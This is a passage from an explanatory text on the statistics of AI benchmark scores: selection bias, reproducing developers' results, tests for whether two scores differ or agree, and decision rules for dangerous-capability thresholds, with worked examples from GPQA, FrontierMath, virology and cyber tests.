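Luck in the choice of items does not contribute to this bias, because all the configurations face the same items and their scores rise or fall together. An outsider who reruns the winner of five such configurations should expect a score about 3 points lower, although nobody made a mistake. The developer can avoid the bias by choosing the configuration with one set of runs and publishing the score from a fresh set. Running every configuration four times as often before choosing would halve the bias.

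If the configurations really differ, the highest score mostly reflects that difference, and it is the right score to use for the most a model can do. OpenAI describes the scores on the Astra launch page as "the maximum at any effort". In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, effort clearly affects the score, so taking the maximum adds little bias. With the adapter, the six scores average 98.3%. The highest, 99.9%, came from high effort and not from either of the two levels above it, so part of the 1.6-point gap between the highest score and the average may be luck.

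OpenAI also selected among attempts within a test when it reported hacking results for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It made 16 attempts at each challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If this means the 12 most successful attempts, a challenge counts as solved whenever any of the 16 succeeded. When each attempt has a 10% chance of success, that raises the chance of counting the challenge as solved from 72% to 81%.

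Selection can also happen across whole models. Messing cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented that 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before launch and that only the top scorer's result became public. Messing estimated what picking the best of 27 equally good variants would gain in Elo points, the arena's rating scale:

| Who decides the matches | 4,676 matches in total | 3,464 votes per model |
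|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges with five prompts | 32 | 7 |

When people vote, collecting more votes removes most of the advantage a developer gains by trying many variants. But a single AI judge's preferences stay the same however many matches it grades, so a developer can keep trying variants until one suits those preferences.

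### One test in several institutes

Government AI institutes have run joint tests to find out how much such choices matter, through a network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI, 2026). The US, UK and Singapore institutes led the first exercise, a pilot on one model in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The institutes concluded from these two exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

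The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on two public hacking tests, Cybench and Intercode. They first agreed on a common baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied some of the settings.

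One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, and the other hardly changed, so testing at a single temperature can favour one model over another. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. Extra tokens did help on the cyber ranges described earlier, but those tests used far larger budgets and longer tasks. Removing a single tool or changing a single prompt had no significant effect, although the institutes note that they tested few variations and had little statistical power.

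The two models also encountered faults in the test's virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Repeating the runs would have repeated the faults. The institutes found them by reading transcripts of the attempts.

In the other half of the exercise, led by Singapore, two models acted as agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information, and two others judged them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks, which the institutes used in nine languages. The institutes took most of the tasks from public tests but rewrote some, for example by turning a question about how to do something into an instruction to do it. They also replaced tools simulated by a language model with tools they programmed by hand, because the model's replies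 varied between attempts. Scores from this exercise are therefore not comparable with published scores on the original tests.

Refusing a malicious request counted as a pass and refusing a harmless one as a fail. The two automated judges' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages the judges were more lenient. An institute that relied on either judge alone would have reported different pass rates from one that used human reviewers, even with identical transcripts.

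## Deciding whether two scores disagree

An auditor who matches the items, harness and scoring rules as closely as possible will usually still get a slightly different score from the developer's, and then has to decide whether chance could have produced the gap. Many readers judge this by looking at the error bars, which often gives the wrong answer.

### Two rules of thumb that fail

Two scores can disagree even if their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose one evaluator measures 60% on 100 items and another measures 45% on 100 different items. The textbook intervals overlap, running from 50% to 70% and from 35% to 55%. But if the two systems were equally capable, chance would produce a gap of 15 points or more only about 3% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the *p-value*, and they usually call a gap *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 5%.

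Requiring two scores' 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether the scores differ, because two independent scores seldom both miss their true values by a lot in opposite directions. If each score has a standard error of $s$, the gap between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{s^2+s^2}$, or 1.41$s$. The gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 times that, or 2.8$s$, but the intervals stop overlapping only when it exceeds 3.9$s$. If the two systems are identical, the intervals fail to overlap about once in 180 comparisons, not once in 20. Intervals that don't overlap indicate a significant difference, so the test errs only by missing significant differences.

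When an auditor faithfully repeats a test with the same number of fresh items, the reproduced score falls outside the developer's 95% interval about one time in six. With a quarter as many items, it falls outside 38% of the time. These rates are higher than the 5% some readers expect because the reproduced score has noise of its own.

If the auditor reruns the same items, this rule is too lenient instead. The developer's interval usually allows for variation from the choice of items, which doesn't affect a rerun on the same items. With a score near 50% and a within-item variance of 0.10, a faithful single rerun falls outside the interval only about 3% of the time. A reproduced score can therefore fall inside the interval even when the set-ups differ.

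The right method depends on what the two parties have published and what the auditor wants to show:

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Both parties give a score, the number of items and the number of runs | Interval for the difference |
| An auditor wants to know in advance which scores would be surprising | Prediction interval |
| Either side has only a few attempts, or a score near 0% or 100% | Fisher's exact test |
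| Both sides share their marks on each item | Paired test |
| An auditor wants to claim that the scores agree | Equivalence test |
| Both sides have estimated all their sources of error, including the harness | $E_n$ number |

### The interval for a difference

If the two scores are $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

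Dividing the gap by the square root gives $z$, the number of standard errors between the scores. The gap is significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The standard errors have to match the question. If the two parties used different items, each standard error must include luck in the choice of items. If they used the same $n$ items, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ runs, only the within-item variance matters, and the standard error of the difference is

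$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{R_1}+\frac{1}{R_2}\right)}$$

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmark tests, compared developers' published scores on the science test GPQA with its own and found no significant differences. It used only its own standard error, treating the developers' scores as exact, which makes gaps look more significant than they are. However, both parties used the same questions, so if that standard error included chance variation from the choice of questions, it was too large, which makes gaps look less significant.

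Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. The 10-point gap is more than three times that margin and probably comes from a difference in settings. Epoch notes that other testers often do not report their prompt and temperature, so it could not determine the exact cause.

### The prediction interval for a second score

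An auditor can work out before a rerun which scores would be surprising. If the developer used $n$ items and the auditor will use $m$ fresh ones, the second score should fall in this range 95% of the time:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

For the earlier example of 47 correct answers out of 108, the confidence interval runs from 34% to 53%, but the prediction interval for another 108 items runs from 30% to 57%. If the auditor instead reruns the same 108 items once and the within-item variance is 0.10, the prediction interval narrows to 35% to 52%.

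If someone has already run a test many times, the spread of those scores can replace the formula. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use tools, in one configuration with 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 67% to 72%, but the prediction interval for the next run is about 58% to 81%. An auditor who compared a new run with the confidence interval would often find a disagreement where there was none.

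The spread includes noise from the grader, because an AI model writes new grading criteria for each run and judges the answers by them. If attempts were independent and marked right or wrong, the standard deviation at this average would be at most 4.7 points. The measured 5.4 is slightly higher, which may be chance, because 23 runs give a standard deviation only to within about 15%.

### Fisher's exact test for small counts

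For small counts, the normal approximation behind the $z$ formula is unreliable. *Fisher's exact test*, which OpenAI used on its models' disallowed answers, instead counts the ways in which the successes could have fallen. Suppose that two parties made $n_1$ and $n_2$ attempts and got $K$ successes in total. If both had the same pass probability, the chance that the first party got exactly $k$ of the successes is

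$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{n_1}{k}\binom{n_2}{K-k}}{\binom{n_1+n_2}{K}}$$

The two-sided p-value is the sum of these chances over every split that is no more likely than the observed one.

GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Suppose that another laboratory also makes ten attempts:

| Other laboratory's successes | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.170 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.070 |
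| 8 of 10 | 0.023 |

The other laboratory would need 8 successes, four times as many, for the test to find a significant difference. A lower result could never be significant, since even 0 successes against 2 gives a p-value of 0.47. The middle row also matches a real comparison between two models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the same range in 7 of 10 attempts, so its lead over GPT-5.5 is not significant on this test alone.

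With so few attempts, the test often misses large differences. If the true pass probabilities were 20% and 70%, it would detect the difference only 43% of the time. It also produces false alarms less often than the nominal 5%. If both laboratories had a pass probability of 50%, only 1.3% of comparisons would give a significant result.

An interval for the difference can therefore give a different verdict. Robert Newcombe published a method in 1998 that combines the Wilson limits of the two scores. If $\hat p_1$ is the higher score and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper Wilson limits, the interval runs from

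$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat p_2)^2} \quad \text{to} \quad \hat p_1 - \hat p_2 + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_2 - l_2)^2}$$

If one evaluator's model succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts and another's in 2 of 10, the 95% Newcombe confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 to 74 percentage points. That just excludes zero, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. When two reasonable methods disagree like this, the evidence is borderline, and ten more attempts by each evaluator would tell you more than choosing between the methods.

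Fisher's test assumes that attempts are independent. It therefore suits repeated attempts at one task, or single runs on two different sets of items, but not pooled results from several runs on the same items.

### Paired tests when both sides share item results

If both parties ran the same items and share their marks, an auditor can compare the results item by item. *McNemar's test* uses only the items that exactly one of the two runs solved. If the two systems are equally capable, each of these items is equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly.

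Suppose that the developer's run solves 39 of 60 items (65%) and the auditor's solves 33 (55%). Without item results, $z$ is 1.1 and the p-value is 0.26. With them, the answer depends on how the six-item gap arose:

| Only the developer's run solved | Only the auditor's run solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 items | 0 items | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.238 |

In the first row, the developer solved six items that the auditor missed, and the auditor solved none that the developer missed. A split this uneven is unlikely to be chance, so the auditor could look for a common cause in those six items, such as a missing file.

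When each side has several runs, the auditor can take the difference $d_i$ between the two success rates on each item and compute

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

Pairing helps more when the correlation $r$ between the two sets of item scores is higher. If both scores have a standard error of $s$, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for pairs of leading models on popular tests, which makes the standard error 16% to 45% smaller than in an unpaired comparison. Two single runs of the same model should correlate even more strongly. Their correlation equals the intraclass correlation, which had a median of 0.74 in the LeetCode study by Zhou and colleagues. A correlation that high would roughly halve the standard error.

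Few developers publish item results for their dangerous capability tests, so outsiders can seldom use a paired test.

### Why "no significant difference" on 60 items says little

The *power* of a comparison is the chance that it will detect a difference that really exists. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level with separate sets of items, each side needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

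items, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The table applies this to scores centred on 50% and shows what a 60-item test could detect:

| True gap | Items per side for 80% power | Power with 60 items per side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,566 | 9% |
| 10 points | 389 | 20% |
| 20 points | 95 | 61% |
| 30 points | 40 | 93% |

An auditor comparing two scores from 60 items each would miss a real 10-point gap four times out of five. Even if both parties measured 50%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −18 to +18 points. With sets this small, a finding of "no significant difference" is mainly a result of the test's size.

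Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. With 60 items per side, an observed gap must be about 18 points or more to be significant, so if the true gap is 10 points, every significant gap will be at least 75% larger than that.

Rerunning the same items gives much more statistical power. With a within-item variance of 0.10, each side needs about 157 attempts to detect a 10-point gap, which takes three runs of a 60-item test. Detecting a 5-point gap takes 11 runs per side. The developer has to supply some of these runs, because the auditor's extra runs cannot reduce the noise in a developer's single run.

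False alarms become more likely as an auditor makes more comparisons. If four faithful reruns each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that with four tests a rerun counts as a disagreement only if its p-value is below 1.25%.

### The equivalence test for claiming agreement

An auditor who wants to report that a score was reproduced needs a test that requires proof of agreement. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that shrinking a model leaves it almost as good, points out that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". If failing to detect a difference counted as agreement, a careless developer could make any two models appear to agree by using very few items.

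In an *equivalence test*, the evaluator first chooses a margin $m$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least $m$ in either direction, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets out. The evaluator rejects this assumption if two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, show that the difference is above $-m$ and below $+m$. The evaluator can get the same result more easily by computing the 90% interval for the difference, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, and checking that all of it lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

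Two scores can differ significantly and still be equivalent, meaning that the difference falls within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' results on English and Korean versions of logic puzzles, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. The gap was significant for four models under McNemar's test, but none of these four gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the 90% interval for the difference between two models' ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229 on a five-point scale, and so excluded zero but stayed within the chosen margin of 0.25.

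A smaller margin requires more items or more runs. When two systems score near 50% on separate sets of items, each needs about 430 items for an 80% chance of showing that the scores agree within 10 points, and about 1,700 for 5 points, even if the two systems are identical. When both are tested on the same 60 items and the within-item variance is 0.10, each system needs three runs for 10 points and 12 for 5.

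*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points on 1,037 law school admission questions. On an official test with 77 questions, where each question is worth 1.3 percentage points, it did no equivalence testing and reported only significance tests. That was the right choice, but a non-significant result on the 77 questions does not show whether two scores agree.

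Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the results, because almost any two scores count as equivalent under a wide enough margin. For a capability test, a sensible margin is the smallest difference that would change a decision about safeguards.

### The $E_n$ number

Laboratories that calibrate instruments have long had the same problem. An organiser sends an object, such as a metal weight, from one laboratory to the next, and each one reports a measurement $x$ with an *expanded uncertainty* $U$, usually two standard errors. The organiser compares each result with a reference value:

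$$E_n = \frac{x_{\text{lab}} - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{U_{\text{lab}}^2 + U_{\text{ref}}^2}}$$

An $E_n$ between −1 and 1 counts as satisfactory. If $U$ covered only random noise, $E_n$ would be $z/2$. But in laboratory practice $U$ also includes errors that do not average out, such as a slightly wrong reference scale, and the same practice would suit AI tests.

Suppose two evaluators get scores ten points apart, each with a standard error of 2 points. Then $E_n$ is 1.8, a clear disagreement. If each also allows for a harness effect with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the value Messing estimated for Terminal-Bench, $E_n$ falls to 0.9, and the scores are compatible with two equally good measurements of the same model in different harnesses.

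An evaluator can also make $E_n$ small by declaring a very large uncertainty, so a satisfactory value is informative only if both uncertainties are small enough to be useful.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on the virology test

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions written by SecureBio. It also published SecureBio's own results, in which the strongest configuration scored 53.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The gap is 2.0 points, and its significance depends on what the two parties had in common:

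| Assumption | Standard error of the gap | z |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of items, one run each | 3.8 points | 0.5 |
| Same 322 items, within-item variance 0.10, 1 run against 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Same 322 items, within-item variance 0.10, 3 runs against 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Same 322 items, within-item variance 0.03, 3 runs against 10 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

The first two rows suggest that the scores agree. With separate items, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.5 to +9.5 points. With the same items, it runs from −1.6 to +5.6.

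However, the second row's figure of 1 run cannot be right. No whole number of correct answers out of 350 or 700 gives 55.5%, so OpenAI must have averaged at least three complete runs if it marked each answer right or wrong. The same holds for 322 questions. With three runs, $z$ rises to 1.7.

The variance of 0.10 also looks too high. SecureBio (2026) gives a margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on the 322 questions and 0.6 points on the 96 questions of World Class Bio. If both margins are standard errors from ten runs, the within-item variance is about 0.03 on both sets. GPT-5.6 Sol may vary more than GPT-5.5, but if it doesn't, chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

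That conclusion only applies if both parties used the same questions, and they may not have. OpenAI's July card describes 350 questions, while SecureBio's spring report on GPT-5.5 gave the test's length as 322. If OpenAI's set contained those 322 plus 28 others, and the model scored 53.5% on the 322, it would have needed about 79% on the other 28 to reach 55.5% overall, so the added questions would have to be much easier than the rest.

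It is also unclear whether the two scores used the same model and harness. SecureBio tested several pre-release versions, and its 53.5% is probably the score of about 54% that it reports for the launch candidate without the Codex harness. OpenAI plots its scores across levels of reasoning effort, and 55.5% is probably the highest score on that curve. Both numbers may therefore be the best of several configurations, which would bias each slightly upward.

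The two parties most likely tested slightly different things, and chance may also have contributed to the gap. Without results for each item, an outsider cannot separate these causes. The gap matters little here, because both scores are more than 20 points above OpenAI's 31% threshold.

### Two real disagreements

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. On April 18, 2025, Epoch published its own result for the released model, about 10%. Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI’s o3* that both the model and the test had changed. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version on 180 problems, and Epoch tested the released model on 290.

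The gap between 25% of 180 problems and 10% of 290 is too large for chance. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, so $z$ is 4.1 and the 95% interval runs from 8 to 22 points. If the later set contained all of the earlier one, the change of problems does not explain the gap either, because a model that solves 45 of the 180 problems would score 15.5% on the 290 even if it failed every new one. In that case, the released o3 must have failed at least 16 problems that the earlier version had solved.

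Computing power is a better explanation. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI had described the 25% as a score obtained with aggressive use of computing at test time, and that the lower-bound score in OpenAI's December results matched Epoch's. On another test, the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, ARC Prize found that the preview version of o3 scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for o3-mini, which scored over 32% with a Python tool in OpenAI's test but 11% in Epoch's. Rerunning the current version of FrontierMath can't settle these cases, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, and the set now has 338 problems.

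A developer can avoid some of these arguments by first reproducing a score that somebody else has published. Anthropic did this with Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research, when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Terminal-Bench had published scores for two older Claude models, with three attempts per task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that its set-up reproduces both scores "within noise". The table adds the public score for Fable 5.1 itself, which appeared later on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*:

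| Model | Public leaderboard | Anthropic | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | 29.0% | −1.0 points | at most 0.5 in size |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | 24.7% | +3.3 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | 52.6% | +12.6 | at least 3.3 |

All the attempts are on the same 70 tasks, so pooling them as if they were independent gives the largest possible standard error and the smallest possible $z$. The higher $z$ values for the two older models use a within-item variance estimated from Anthropic's standard errors. Neither gap is significant, so Anthropic's statement is correct, but a non-significant gap does not prove close agreement. For Fable 5, the 90% interval reaches at least 6 points, so the scores would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

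Anthropic's published standard errors are too large for this comparison. They are 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model, and Anthropic explains that most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because each model solves two thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. The leaderboard used the same tasks, so this uncertainty is common to both scores. An auditor who applied a standard error of 4 points to each score would dismiss even an 11-point gap as noise.

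Anthropic reports standard errors of only 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. Treating all 660 or 990 attempts as independent gives the same values, so Anthropic probably calculated standard errors differently for different tests. Readers should therefore try to reproduce a published standard error from the score and the number of attempts before using it in the difference formula.

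The gap for Fable 5.1 is much larger than noise would explain. Snorkel AI lists the same harness, Claude Code, at the same maximum effort, and gives no reason for the difference. Reproducing the older models' scores makes a general fault in Anthropic's set-up less likely, but the cause could still be something that affects only the new model, such as its safeguards or a change in its software.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and when the safeguards intervened on biology tasks, Claude Opus 5 did the work instead. If the leaderboard had counted those interventions as failures, Fable 5.1 should have scored unusually low on the life sciences. It scored 38.6% there, close to its 40.0% overall, so this explanation is not very convincing.

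Published scores can also change soon after release. Fortune (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that one score listed for Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI told the magazine that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. An auditor should save a dated copy of the page with the score, because a gap of several points may come from a correction the developer has already made.

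## Scores close to a threshold

An auditor comparing two scores wants to know how far apart they are, but when a score can trigger safeguards, the auditor needs to know which side of the threshold the model's true value is on. At a threshold of 80%, true accuracies of 60% and 79% lead to the same decision, while 79% and 81% lead to opposite ones.

The decision can go wrong in two ways. In a *false alarm*, the developer adds safeguards that the model does not need, which delays the release and blocks some legitimate users. In a *miss*, the developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. ISO/IEC (2012), an international guide, makes a similar distinction for product tests, between the consumer's risk of receiving a faulty item and the producer's risk of rejecting a good one. It lets the tester move the acceptance limit to balance the two risks. For a dangerous capability,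 a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm, so the acceptance limit should not automatically be the threshold.

### GPT-5.6 Terra at 84.1%

OpenAI set a threshold of 80% for its 60-question tacit knowledge test. GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the July 2026 family, scored highest of the three, with 84.1% when refusals count as correct. If that score came from a single run, its 95% Wilson interval would be about 73% to 91%, with the threshold well inside it.

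Suppose that a model answers 60 new questions of the same kind once each. It reaches the threshold if it gets at least 48 right:

| True accuracy | Chance of reaching 80% |
|---|---|
| 75% | 23% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 85% | 89% |

A model with a true accuracy of 75% would therefore cause a false alarm nearly one time in four, and a model at 85% would score below the threshold about one time in ten. On a test this short, counting exactly 48 correct answers as below the threshold would change these error rates to 15% and 18%, respectively.

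OpenAI probably made several runs, because 84.1% of 60 is not a whole number. Assuming complete runs and ordinary rounding, it made at least nine. If Terra's repeated attempts are as strongly correlated as those in the LeetCode study by Zhou and colleagues, nine runs would narrow the interval for new questions only to about 74% to 90%. The standard error for the same 60 questions would be about 0.8 points, so Terra would be clearly above 80% on this set. But the threat comes from people working on other laboratory problems, so the wider interval is the relevant one.

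### Weighing the two errors

Research on quality control in manufacturing has a formula for this choice. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) deals with production processes, whose "capability" is how reliably they stay within tolerances. If a wrong acceptance costs $\lambda$ times as much as a wrong rejection, the inspector should accept a process only if its probability of being faulty is at most

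$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For an AI model, acceptance means release without the extra safeguards. The rule then requires the score to lie a certain number of standard errors below the threshold. The table shows the limit for a threshold of 80%:

| A miss costs, compared with a false alarm | Highest acceptable chance that the model is above the threshold | Limit with 60 items | Limit with 240 items |
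|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 50% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 73.4% | 76.7% |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 68.0% | 74.0% |

Comparing the score directly with the threshold is the best rule only if wrongly concluding that the capability is above the threshold is as harmful as wrongly concluding that it is below. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) treats the fixed safety margins that many factories use as rough versions of a rule that weighs the harm from each error.

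Terra's case is easier to decide than its interval suggests. With a uniform prior, a score of 84.1% on 60 questions gives about a 75% chance that the true accuracy is above 80%. Releasing the model without safeguards would therefore make sense only if needless safeguards were at least three times as bad as a miss. A score of 76% would be a harder case, because the point estimate would be below 80% but most of the ratios in the table would still lead to safeguards.

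### Four decision rules

An evaluator with 60 items and a threshold of 80% could use any of these rules:

| Rule | Safeguards apply from | Triggered by a model at 75% | Triggered by a model at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate: the score reaches the threshold | 48 correct | 23% | 89% |
| Proof of safety: safeguards apply unless the upper bound is below the threshold | 43 correct | 78% | 99.8% |
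| Proof of danger: safeguards apply only if the lower bound is above the threshold | 54 correct | 0.3% | 18% |
| Fixed margin of 5 points below the threshold | 45 correct | 57% | 99% |

The bounds are one-sided at 95% confidence. Terra's score of 84.1% would trigger safeguards under every rule except the proof-of-danger rule, which requires 90% on a test of this length.

Comparing the point estimate with the threshold favours neither passing nor failing a model, but it ignores that one kind of error is worse than the other. About 200 items are needed to keep both error rates below 5% for models 5 points from the threshold. More items do not help when a model is exactly on the threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) finds that such a model is accepted about half the time.

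Requiring proof that a model is below the threshold protects the public, but it means developers must add safeguards when results are uncertain. With 60 items, a developer whose model has a true accuracy of 75% will usually have to add them. With about 420 items, it would have an 80% chance of showing that the model is below the threshold. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to run longer tests.

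Requiring proof of danger has the opposite effect, because a developer that wants to avoid safeguards benefits from a short test. With 13 items, even a perfect score would not show with 95% confidence that a model is above the 80% threshold, since a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% gets all 13 right 5.5% of the time. The evaluator needs about 370 items to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model with a true accuracy of 85% is above the threshold, and this rule gives the developer no reason to write them.

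A fixed margin is easy to announce in advance and does not depend on the length of the test. With 60 items, a 5-point margin catches a model exactly on the threshold 87% of the time, and with about 175 items it does so 95% of the time. But a model at 75% will trigger safeguards about half the time, however many items the test has. Google's alert thresholds work similarly, but their margin also allows for progress between two assessments.

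Requiring proof also delays detection as models improve. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model an evaluator who reports the highest level of danger that any test has demonstrated. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity $r$, the chance that they have revealed a crossing once the model is a distance $d$ past the threshold is

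$$1 - e^{-rd}$$

The chance of detection is close to zero just after the crossing, and on average the model gets $1/r$ past the threshold before anyone notices. This analysis is purely theoretical, and it assumes that a test never overstates the danger, so it covers misses but not false alarms.

### How certain is the threshold itself?

OpenAI's thresholds for ProtocolQA Open-Ended (54%) and TroubleshootingBench (36.4%) are the 80th percentiles of panels of 19 and 12 experts.

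The bootstrap shows how much the threshold from a panel of 12 depends on who took part. Each resample of the 12 scores gives a new threshold, its third-best score. Over many repetitions, the new threshold equals the score of:

| Expert in the original panel | Share of repetitions |
|---|---|
| the best | 7% |
| the second-best | 25% |
| the third-best | 29% |
| the fourth-best | 21% |
| the fifth-best | 11% |
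| the sixth-best | 5% |
| a lower-ranked expert | 2% |

These shares hold for any 12 different scores, but the interval's width in points depends on how far apart the experts' scores are. In an invented panel, the experts score 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24, 27, 30, 33, 36, 41 and 50%. The threshold is 36%, close to OpenAI's, but the 95% bootstrap interval runs from 27% to 50%, with a standard error of 5.8 points. For 19 experts, the interval runs from the eighth-best score to the second-best.

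GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, 11.6 points above the threshold. If the standard error of its score is about 5 points and the threshold is exact, the lead is 2.3 standard errors. Including the invented panel's uncertainty reduces the lead to 1.5 standard errors.

Uncertainty in a threshold also matters when the model scores below it. Sol scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA, and if that comes from a single run of 108 questions, the one-sided upper bound is 51%. That bound would satisfy proof of safety if the threshold were fixed at 54%, but a second panel of 19 could easily have set the threshold below 51%.

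The 80% threshold on the tacit knowledge test is the score of the experts' most common answers on the same 60 questions. If the vote was close on ten of them, and another panel would get each of those ten right half the time, the threshold would have a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with Terra's lead of 4.1.

A developer can reasonably use a fixed threshold to decide when safeguards apply, since the threshold is a policy choice and everyone needs a number to plan around. But a score of 37% does not prove that the model is better than 80% of experts. The choice of percentile can also matter more than the sampling error. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, while Anthropic considers a model notable from 22.1%, the average expert score. A model that scored 26% would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

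### Estimating very small chances of success

For some tasks, even a success rate of 1% would be worrying, and a short test will usually show no successes at all. Zero successes still give an upper bound on the rate, but the bound isn't very informative when success is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 prompts without a harmful answer reduce the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of about 14. If it is 0.1%, the same result reduces the odds by only 23%. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts in the first case and about 4,600 in the second. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how serious each of the two possible errors would be.

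In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get around this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their *milestone method* divides a long task into steps that the model must complete in order. The evaluator starts the model at the beginning of each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\cdot P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

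For example, a model that passes each of four milestones 30% of the time completes the task 0.81% of the time. In 100 full attempts, an evaluator would see no successes 44% of the time, and the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. With 100 attempts at each milestone, which takes about as much compute if the milestones are equally long, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points.

If the model also failed at the milestones, the team used *expert best-of-N*. At each step the model writes several possible continuations, and a human expert reads them from most to least probable and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks number $i$, the step gets a probability of $1/(i(i+1))$. The estimate for the task is the product of these probabilities over all the steps.

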